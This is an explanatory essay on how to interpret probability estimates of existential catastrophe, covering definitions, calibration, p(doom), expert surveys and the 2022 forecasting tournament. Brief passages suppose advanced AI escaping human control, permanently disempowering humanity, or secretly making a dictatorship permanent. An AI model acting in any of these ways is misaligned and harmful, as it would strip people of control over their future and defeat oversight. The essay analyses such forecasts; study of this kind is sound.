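# Interpreting probabilistic forecasts of existential catastrophe

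## What does it mean to put a probability on an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe, or a particular threat that could cause one, such as an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system that its makers cannot control. Philosophers and scientists who study these risks often express them as probabilities. In the best-known estimate, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six (*The Precipice*, 2020). In a 2008 informal poll of mainly academic experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The UK Treasury's 2006 review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, which compounds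 to 9.5% over a century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites the poll and the Treasury figure in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calls estimates of 10–20% fairly typical among people who have examined the matter, but warns that they rest heavily on subjective judgment.

These numbers are less alike than they look. The Treasury's economists needed a rate for discounting future benefits, the people in the poll gave their opinions, and Ord considered each threat separately. The numbers also don't all refer to the same event.

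### Which event?

Ord's figure is the probability that humanity's long-term potential will be destroyed this century, and extinction is only one way for that to happen. People often misreport it as the probability of extinction. Ord's own description in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years", makes that mistake easy. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is closer to his meaning. Its introduction gives our long-term future a one in six chance of "being extinguished" this century.

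The wider concept goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For instance, civilisation might collapse and never recover, or a totalitarian regime might permanently control the whole world. These outcomes differ from other global catastrophes because they are permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also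 prevent the rest of human history.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds problems with most of the candidate definitions. Defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species fails because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only in the heat death of the universe, and because our descendants might evolve into another species without any loss. Defining it as the destruction of humanity's potential is also difficult, because the meaning of "potential" is unclear. If it means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe.

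Greaves instead measures the loss in expected value, where expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future has a value of 100 and a future under the dictatorship has a value of 0. After the takeover, the best case is still 100, but a free future has only a 1% chance, so the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. Greaves ends up defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Large" might mean 90% or 50%, and she takes immediate, painless extinction as the baseline for a total loss.

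A forecast of existential catastrophe therefore involves two probabilities, one assigned to the event and one within the event's definition. Someone who gives 10% to an existential catastrophe is giving 10% to an event that would make a good future very unlikely. The survivors might not know that it had happened. In another of Greaves's cases, AI technology has secretly made a dictatorship permanent, while everyone outside the inner circle still reasonably hopes it will fall.

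### Frequency, chance and credence

A forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. She might mean a frequency, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. She might mean a chance, a probability that belongs to the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The usual candidate for a chance is a radium atom's probability of decaying within a year, roughly 0.0004. Or she might be reporting her credence, which is her degree of belief in rain, on a scale from 0 to 1, given the measurements she has.

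The choice makes little practical difference for rain, because tomorrow is one of many days and anyone can count the wet ones. The frequency reading breaks down for extinction because, as the data scientist Steven Stern points out in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the event could not be repeated. Counting similar events instead doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide which events are similar, and different decisions give different numbers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, if humanity is classed as an animal species, it belongs to a group that includes every species that ever lived, about 99% of which are extinct. If it is classed as a technological civilisation, it is the only known case, and it still exists.

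Frequencies can help estimate parts of the total. Stern cites the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who in 2022 used the history of impacts on the moon to estimate the odds of an extinction-level asteroid impact in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. Even here, Ord's estimate is about 300 times higher, at 1 in a million. But asteroids add very little to Ord's total of one in six. He gives 1 in 1,000 to climate change and 1 in 10 to "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, so more than half of his total comes from a threat with no past cases to count.

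The chance reading fits badly as well. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, so the chance was zero all along. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its time, because people then did not know this, and they had to decide on the basis of what they knew. Greaves has more patience with chances. She allows that theories of political behaviour might contain real ones, which would make sense of President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis lay between one in three and even. But such a chance depends on the level at which one describes the world, and she ends up preferring probabilities that depend on evidence. (Whether the world contains chances at all if its future is already fixed is a further dispute.)

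The remaining interpretation is credence. For Bostrom, the relevant probability is roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer *should* have, given the evidence now available. Ord, who gives a figure of one in six, and Stern, who says he would rank AI extinction much lower, disagree about what the evidence supports, which Greaves calls evidential probability. If Ord's figure described only his own state of mind, Stern would not be contradicting him. This kind of probability can change with new evidence, so a lower figure in 2030 would not prove that one in six was unreasonable in 2020.

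P(doom) is a nickname for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term seems to have started as a jibe. Tim Tyler, who says he used it from about 2009, wrote in a 2010 online comment that people interested in p(DOOM) might be unwise to consult an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion in 2021, and it became common after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It is unclear whether or how the term passed from Tyler to Shah.

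### Bets and track records

Nobody can observe a credence directly, so philosophers have tied it to behaviour, especially betting. Suppose a ticket pays £6 only if it rains tomorrow. Someone whose credence in rain is one in six should regard £1 as a fair price for it. Betting also gives a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they would lose 20p whatever the weather.

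If the ticket pays out on extinction instead of rain, its buyer and seller will both be dead when it wins. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would make such a bet. The ticket is worthless both to a buyer who is sure of extinction and to one who thinks it impossible, so we can't infer what either believes from its price. One can reverse the payments, so that the pessimist takes £100 today and repays more if humanity is still around in thirty years. But the terms then depend partly on interest rates and on how badly he wants the money now, which makes his credence harder to infer. Catastrophes short of extinction would leave people alive to collect, but they would first have to agree that the loss was permanent, and they could always wait another century to see whether it was.

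Track records offer another test. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events occur: of 100 days with a 60% forecast, about 60 are wet. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, states the condition in a general form. Let *p*ᵢ be the forecast for event *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated over a set of *d* events when

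$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

that is, when they add up to the number of events that occur. With *d* = 1 the right-hand side is either 0 or 1, and a forecast of one in six equals neither. Taken alone, it cannot be calibrated, whatever happens.

Stern sees no reason to think Ord's numbers are calibrated, and suggests reading them only as a ranking, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. That reading discards too much, because dividing every figure in Ord's table by a thousand would preserve the ranking but lose the table's message. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own caveat that the figures aim at "the right order of magnitude". That is far from precise, but it is much more informative than a ranking.

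### Probabilities as the output of a method

Benedikt Höltgen, a researcher at the University of Potsdam, rejects the split between probabilities in the world and probabilities in people's minds. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone reduces the situation to a few features, which Höltgen calls an abstraction, and then feeds them to a predictor, a rule or model that returns a number. For rain, the features include temperature and air pressure, and the predictor may be a computer model.

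Höltgen thinks dice are no different. A gambler calculates the odds from the symmetry of the die alone, ignoring the croupier and the table. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos and showed that it could predict roulette better than symmetry does. Höltgen also gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently might have reached another number, and on Höltgen's account neither number would be a property of Jolie.

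Although people construct all these numbers, acting on them is useful over many decisions if they are calibrated. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked without one causes 3. When the forecast probability of rain is *p*, the expected annoyance is 1 − *p* from carrying the umbrella and 3*p* from leaving it at home, so it makes sense to carry it whenever *p* is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, a person who follows the rule will suffer exactly the total annoyance she predicted. She can predict this total without knowing which days will be wet, because every soaking is equally bad for her and only the number of soakings matters.

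Höltgen's guarantee seems hard to extend to existential catastrophe, because it covers sets of events that matter equally to the person deciding, and hardly anything else matters as much as the end of humanity. He discusses a milder case, the choice of a treatment for breast cancer, and concedes that we can't hope for calibration across only a few such grave decisions. He thinks a good record on other forecasts still lends a single forecast some support, perhaps only a little, and that someone facing such a decision may have reason to be more risk-averse than usual.

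How much a track record supports a forecast depends on which forecasts the record covers. Höltgen calculates that if a method's average error over a whole population of forecasts were 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 would show an error below 0.05. A long, good record is therefore strong evidence about the population it fairly represents. But there is no obvious reason to think that a forecast of extinction by 2100 belongs to the same population as forecasts of next year's elections, and nobody can check by waiting. When people have no prediction method they trust, Höltgen calls their situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

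Ord's one in six is therefore a judgment that people can criticise but cannot score for accuracy. A critic may show that it contradicts his other probabilities or neglects some evidence.

### Taking the number apart

Critics can also break the number into pieces, and for that they need conditional probability: the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. To find it, divide the probability that both occur by the probability of the event assumed:

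$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Ord starts from a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. If an AI catastrophe requires AI of that kind, his overall estimate of one in ten for such a catastrophe becomes 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, or one in five, given that the AI arrives. Calibration provides a reason to divide in this way. Höltgen considers a forecaster who makes the same predictions on many occasions and is calibrated both on *B* and on *A* and *B* together. Over the occasions when *B* occurs, she will be calibrated on *A* only if she divides her probability for *A* and *B* together by her probability for *B*.

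Some parts of a forecast are easier to test than the whole. People will be around long enough to see whether AI comes to outperform them at almost everything. Anyone who becomes certain that it will do so this century, and still puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at one in five, should double Ord's overall estimate of one in ten.

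## What must a forecast state to be clear?

Readers need to know exactly what a forecast is of before they can break it down or compare it with another. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, believes it is effectively zero. These two do disagree, but many people who quote different figures are answering different questions, as are some who quote the same figure.

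A complete claim names six things:

- the event, such as human extinction or the wider class of existential catastrophes
- the period in which it would happen
- the cause, if the forecast covers only one
- the conditions that the forecaster assumes
- the person or group whose estimate it is
- whether the figure comes from that person's own reasoning alone, or also weighs other people's opinions

### The event and the period

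*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three events that people often call by one name. Extinction means that no humans are left. Irreversible collapse means that civilisation can never recover, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future, though people might live on in comfort. These outcomes can overlap, so adding their probabilities may overstate the total risk. Extinction is also one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole.

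A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an online essay, shows what happens when people don't define the outcome they are forecasting. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives 5%. Both think AI will very probably disempower humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone, but Bob took "doom" to mean extinction. Alice concludes that he thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he gives it a 95% probability and considers it an acceptable tradeoff. As a result, they never discuss whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

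In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recalls that the team spent probably six months on definitions. Earlier forecasts of AI risk had covered outcomes ranging from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

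The period matters just as much. Some people use p(doom) for the next five or ten years, others for the next century or two, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. In a later project that Karger describes, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the worry disagreed strongly about the risk by 2100. They came close to agreeing when the question had a later deadline and covered more outcomes. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction and also a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.

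### The cause and the conditions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers received one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked for the probability of this happening within 100 years. The third asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which seems to exclude a case where people use an obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone.

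The version with no time limit drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how the event's audience answered an adapted version. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The organisers had added a condition, the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, and had offered ranges to choose from, whereas the researchers had typed a number. The audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Any of these differences could have raised the answers, and their separate effects can't be determined from this comparison.

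A conditional forecast assumes that some condition holds, while an unconditional forecast averages over everything that may happen first, including what people do to prevent the outcome. The two can differ greatly even when the same person makes both. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another online essay, gives its writer's unconditional figure as around 80%. The other 20% comes mostly from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until people know how to do so safely. The writer's figure conditional on somebody building it before then must be well above 80%.

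*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends at least separating the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall probability. One reader objected that the builders will be using different techniques by then, so the conditional figure may be much higher than the actual risk. The same reader expected others to quote the conditional figure without its condition, which is a good reason to state the condition in the same sentence as the number.

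### Whose estimate, and of what kind

Some figures in circulation do not represent anyone's own estimate. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* gives the chance of extinction within about a century as "~10% or 5-19%". That range is based partly on the 2008 poll and partly on the Treasury's 9.5%, which the post describes as a modelling assumption.

Even when a figure is a person's own, it may rest on other people's reasoning. Karger remembers an expert in the tournament who said he was basing his forecasts on Toby Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that Ord was "one random philosopher". Deferring to Ord may be reasonable for someone who hasn't studied the subject, but a reader who treats Ord and the expert as independent sources counts Ord's reasoning twice.

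The effect grows quickly in a group. Suppose a famous forecaster's own reasoning leads her to 40%, and ten other people's reasoning leads each of them to 5%. The average of the eleven is about 8%. If each of the ten moves halfway towards the famous forecaster before announcing a figure, they each announce 22.5%, and a newcomer who averages all eleven announced figures gets about 24%. Her estimate has half the weight in each of the ten figures, so her reasoning now has the weight of six people out of eleven instead of one. If the newcomer also announces 24%, the next person to take an average will count her reasoning again.

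A forecaster can prevent this by giving both numbers, for instance "my own reasoning gives 5%, but after hearing the others I would act on 15%". Anyone combining several forecasts should use the figures from each forecaster's own reasoning. Even those figures aren't fully independent if the forecasters have all read the same arguments.

### Three meanings of 20%

Suppose that Ruth, Karl and Joan each say "my p(doom) is 20%". Asked to spell it out, they might say:

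- Ruth: "My own reasoning gives a 20% probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100, allowing for whatever people do to prevent it."
- Karl: "If AI that outperforms humans at almost every task arrives before 2100, my own reasoning gives a 20% probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100."
- Joan: "After weighing other people's opinions as well as my own reasoning, I give a 20% probability that humanity will someday lose control of its future to AI permanently, allowing for whatever people do to prevent it."

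To compare Karl with Ruth, we need to know how likely Karl thinks it is that such AI will arrive. If he gives that 50%, his probability of a catastrophe by that route is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. His total may be a little higher, because weaker AI might also cause a catastrophe. Write *C* for a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 and *A* for the arrival of the advanced kind:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

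If Karl gives 2% to a catastrophe in the case where advanced AI never arrives, his total is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.11, or 11%. Ruth is then much more pessimistic than Karl, because she gives 20% to extinction alone, while he gives 11% to all existential catastrophes, including extinction.

Joan's claim has no deadline. She might think almost all of the danger lies after 2100, and so be less worried than Karl about this century. And if Ruth's opinion is among those Joan weighed, Joan's 20% is not independent support for Ruth's forecast.

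### Converting between periods

If two forecasts cover different periods, it is sometimes possible to convert one of them. Take a constant risk of 0.2% a year. Humanity then has a 99.8% chance of getting through any given year, and has to do so a hundred times in a row to get through a century. The chance of that is 0.998 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.82, which leaves a risk of about 18%. For a yearly risk *r* and a period of *n* years:

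$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

Multiplying a 0.2% annual risk by 100 years gives 20%, which is slightly too high because humanity can't go extinct in 2080 if it already did in 2050. The error grows over longer periods. For 500 years, multiplying gives 100%, while the correct answer is about 63%. The formula can also convert a risk per century into an annual one. Ord's one in six for a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18% a year.

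All of this assumes that the risk is constant, which is roughly right for asteroids but a bad assumption for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The risk from such a technology may be close to zero until it arrives and very high soon afterwards. Dividing Ord's figure for AI evenly over a hundred years would therefore be a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

Ordinary people don't seem to assume a constant risk either. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. A constant risk that gave 1% over 50 years would give only 2% over 100 and just under 10% over 500. Read as one person's forecast, the medians imply a 4% risk in the second half-century if humanity survives the first, and then about 2% in each half-century after that. It's more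 likely that respondents chose round numbers that looked sensible together than that they expected dangerous technology to arrive after 2068 and later become safer.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament team also surveyed the public, and the results cast doubt on how much such numbers mean. When the team asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These were close to the answers of the experts and superforecasters.

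The team then went back to people from the same sample and showed them the odds of ten events, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Their median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000.

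It is hard to say why, because the team changed both the format and the examples, and did not randomly assign people to the old or new question. The examples probably had some effect. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the team later removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. He wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only trying to say "very low". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected the format instead, since people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another commenter, who had the opposite intuition, wanted a test that gave one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

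Asking for percentages seems to discourage people from giving very small probabilities. In the 2018 survey, where people typed in a percentage, 34% gave a 0% chance of extinction within 50 years, 19% gave 1%, and only 5% gave anything in between. One reader pointed out that someone who agreed with experts that the chance was one in a million might still type 1%, because it feels like the bottom of the scale. The problem was worse in Randle and Eckersley's 2013 survey, where the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

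But the format can't be the whole explanation. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg put the same question, in the same words, to two samples of more than 200 people each. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.0001% or less in the other.

Most people have years of experience with rain forecasts but none with extinction forecasts, so they find weather forecasts easier to interpret. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which Joslyn and colleagues varied how they presented a weather forecast. Whether they expressed it as a probability or as a frequency mattered much less than whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make.

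The respondents seem to have believed that extinction was unlikely without having any settled view of how unlikely, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should be called the public's opinion. Whether this also applies to experts is unknown, because the team had not tried the second format on them or on the superforecasters when Karger gave his interview. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of only a thousand, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 33,000.

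Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable because people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. One remedy is to ask for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. Researchers can test such methods on events whose frequency they know, like deaths from falling fridges, and then use the best ones for questions about extinction. In the meantime, a forecaster can write a probability as "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000" and check that she still believes it.

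### Words instead of numbers

Words can make a forecast unclear too. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the phrase. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Kent, proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%.

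The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for the world's governments, has a similar scale. Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, set it out as follows:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
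| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |

On this scale, "unlikely" describes both a one in six chance of existential catastrophe and a 30% chance of rain. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. It would include both Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change and his 1 in a million for asteroids, although the first is a thousand times the second.

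Readers and writers don't follow such scales closely. In earlier experiments that Juanchich and Sirota review, people saw a chart of how long some laptop batteries had lasted and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the battery will last ... hours." They tended to choose a time at the end of the chart or beyond it. In one experiment, people who chose a time that no battery had reached still judged it 20% likely. The gap was bigger for "possible", which writers used for outcomes that had occurred 10% of the time, while readers generally take it to mean about 50%. A writer who calls extinction "possible" but means 1 in 1,000 could therefore badly mislead readers.

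In their own four experiments, Juanchich and Sirota used projections of sea-level rise instead of batteries. People chose an extreme outcome in 59% of the verbal predictions, and their beliefs about climate change didn't predict who did. Putting a number next to the word made extreme choices less common for low and medium probabilities, but not for high ones. No format reliably made people's estimates of how likely an outcome was match how often it occurred in the projections.

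Words like "high" and "optimistic" are no better. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that "AI risk is high" could mean 2% to one person and 80% to another. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI. When the journalist asked whether she meant the risk was zero, she said maybe 15%. Few listeners would have guessed from the word "optimist" that she meant a risk almost as high as Ord's total for all threats.

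Even a rough number is usually better than a word. A forecaster who worries about false precision can give a range, such as "between 5% and 30%", which is more informative than "unlikely".

### Should people stop using p(doom)?

P(doom) combines a precise-looking number with a very vague word, and some of the people most worried about AI want to stop using the term. *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that it is ambiguous, that opponents dismiss the number as made up, and that quoting a high one has become a way to signal group membership. It recommends describing the exact event to people who understand probability, and saying "it's risky" to everyone else. Describing the exact event is sound advice, but "risky" is also vague.

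Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, also dislikes the term "p(doom)". In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that a useful figure would depend on what people do, and that two people with the same figure may have completely different ideas of how the world works. He adds that most people have no training in calibration, that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it, and that people use the figure like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

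His question is also vague. Readers asked whose policy he meant, a government's or an AI company's. One asked whether "prevent" meant cutting the probability of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Without a probability, it is hard to say what would count as an answer.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the term as a quick way to find out where somebody stands. If an employee of an AI company gives less than 1%, the writer infers that she probably doesn't know the arguments, and explains them. If she gives 80%, they can go straight to discussing what she should do about it. The inference from a low number is too quick, because the tournament's superforecasters had months to discuss the arguments with experts, and their median for AI extinction by 2100 was still below 1%. But the essay is right that the number is a good way to start a conversation, because it naturally leads people to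 ask for the reasons behind it.

The essay suggests asking, for example, how likely AI is to "kill everyone". That question specifies the event and the cause, and is missing only a date. It is as quick as asking for a p(doom), and Bob would have given the same 5%. Alice would then have known that he meant extinction, and could have asked about disempowerment next.

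## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Most people who estimate the risk from a new technology rely on judgment, because there are no past catastrophes to count. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the estimate relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or arguments.

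### How people make the estimates

The simplest models extend a pattern from small events to large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries this with terrorism. The death tolls of more than 13,000 recorded attacks over 50 years follow a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Extending the line to a death toll equal to the world's population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The largest attacks in the data are about a thousand times deadlier than the smallest, and the line has to continue for another factor of ten million. A very slight downward bend in that extension could make the answer a thousand times lower.

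Other models multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that experiments on dangerous flu viruses will start a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when the steps are linked. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver assumed that Trump had to get through six stages with an even chance at each, which multiply to about 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth is better than even. Anyone who splits an AI catastrophe into six steps can make the same mistake.

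The easiest way to produce an estimate is to state an opinion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it. She also says his estimate runs to 2030 rather than over the next decade, which makes his claim much stronger than it was.

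Surveys collect many opinions at once. Structured elicitation goes further and tries to improve them. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Beard and colleagues rated the methods informally:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High |
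| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

The methods that scored best were also hard to use, which helps explain why so many published figures are one person's opinion.

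### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to produce better estimates. Its 169 participants spent months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other, and could earn money for doing this well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most on extinction caused by AI, to which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

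The medians hide even larger disagreements within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less for extinction by AI, and another quarter gave 12% or more. According to titotal, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so at least one expert was wrong by a factor of many thousands or more.

Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The researchers' evidence is that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending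 about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting a week or more for comments, by which time he had forgotten the details.

The makeup of the groups may also have affected the medians. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Dropout rates also differed, at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If the experts who found the subject far-fetched were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would give higher estimates than experts in general.

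In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The project's funder and other effective altruists had suggested the eleven worried participants, all of whom were experts. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

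By the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small movement owed little to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their figures, and three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. (The project counted only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship with a working economy would not have qualified.)

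Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans by 2100 in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen then. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. These forecasts reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants were thinking of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

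### Were the forecasters right about anything?

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither group beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

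Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

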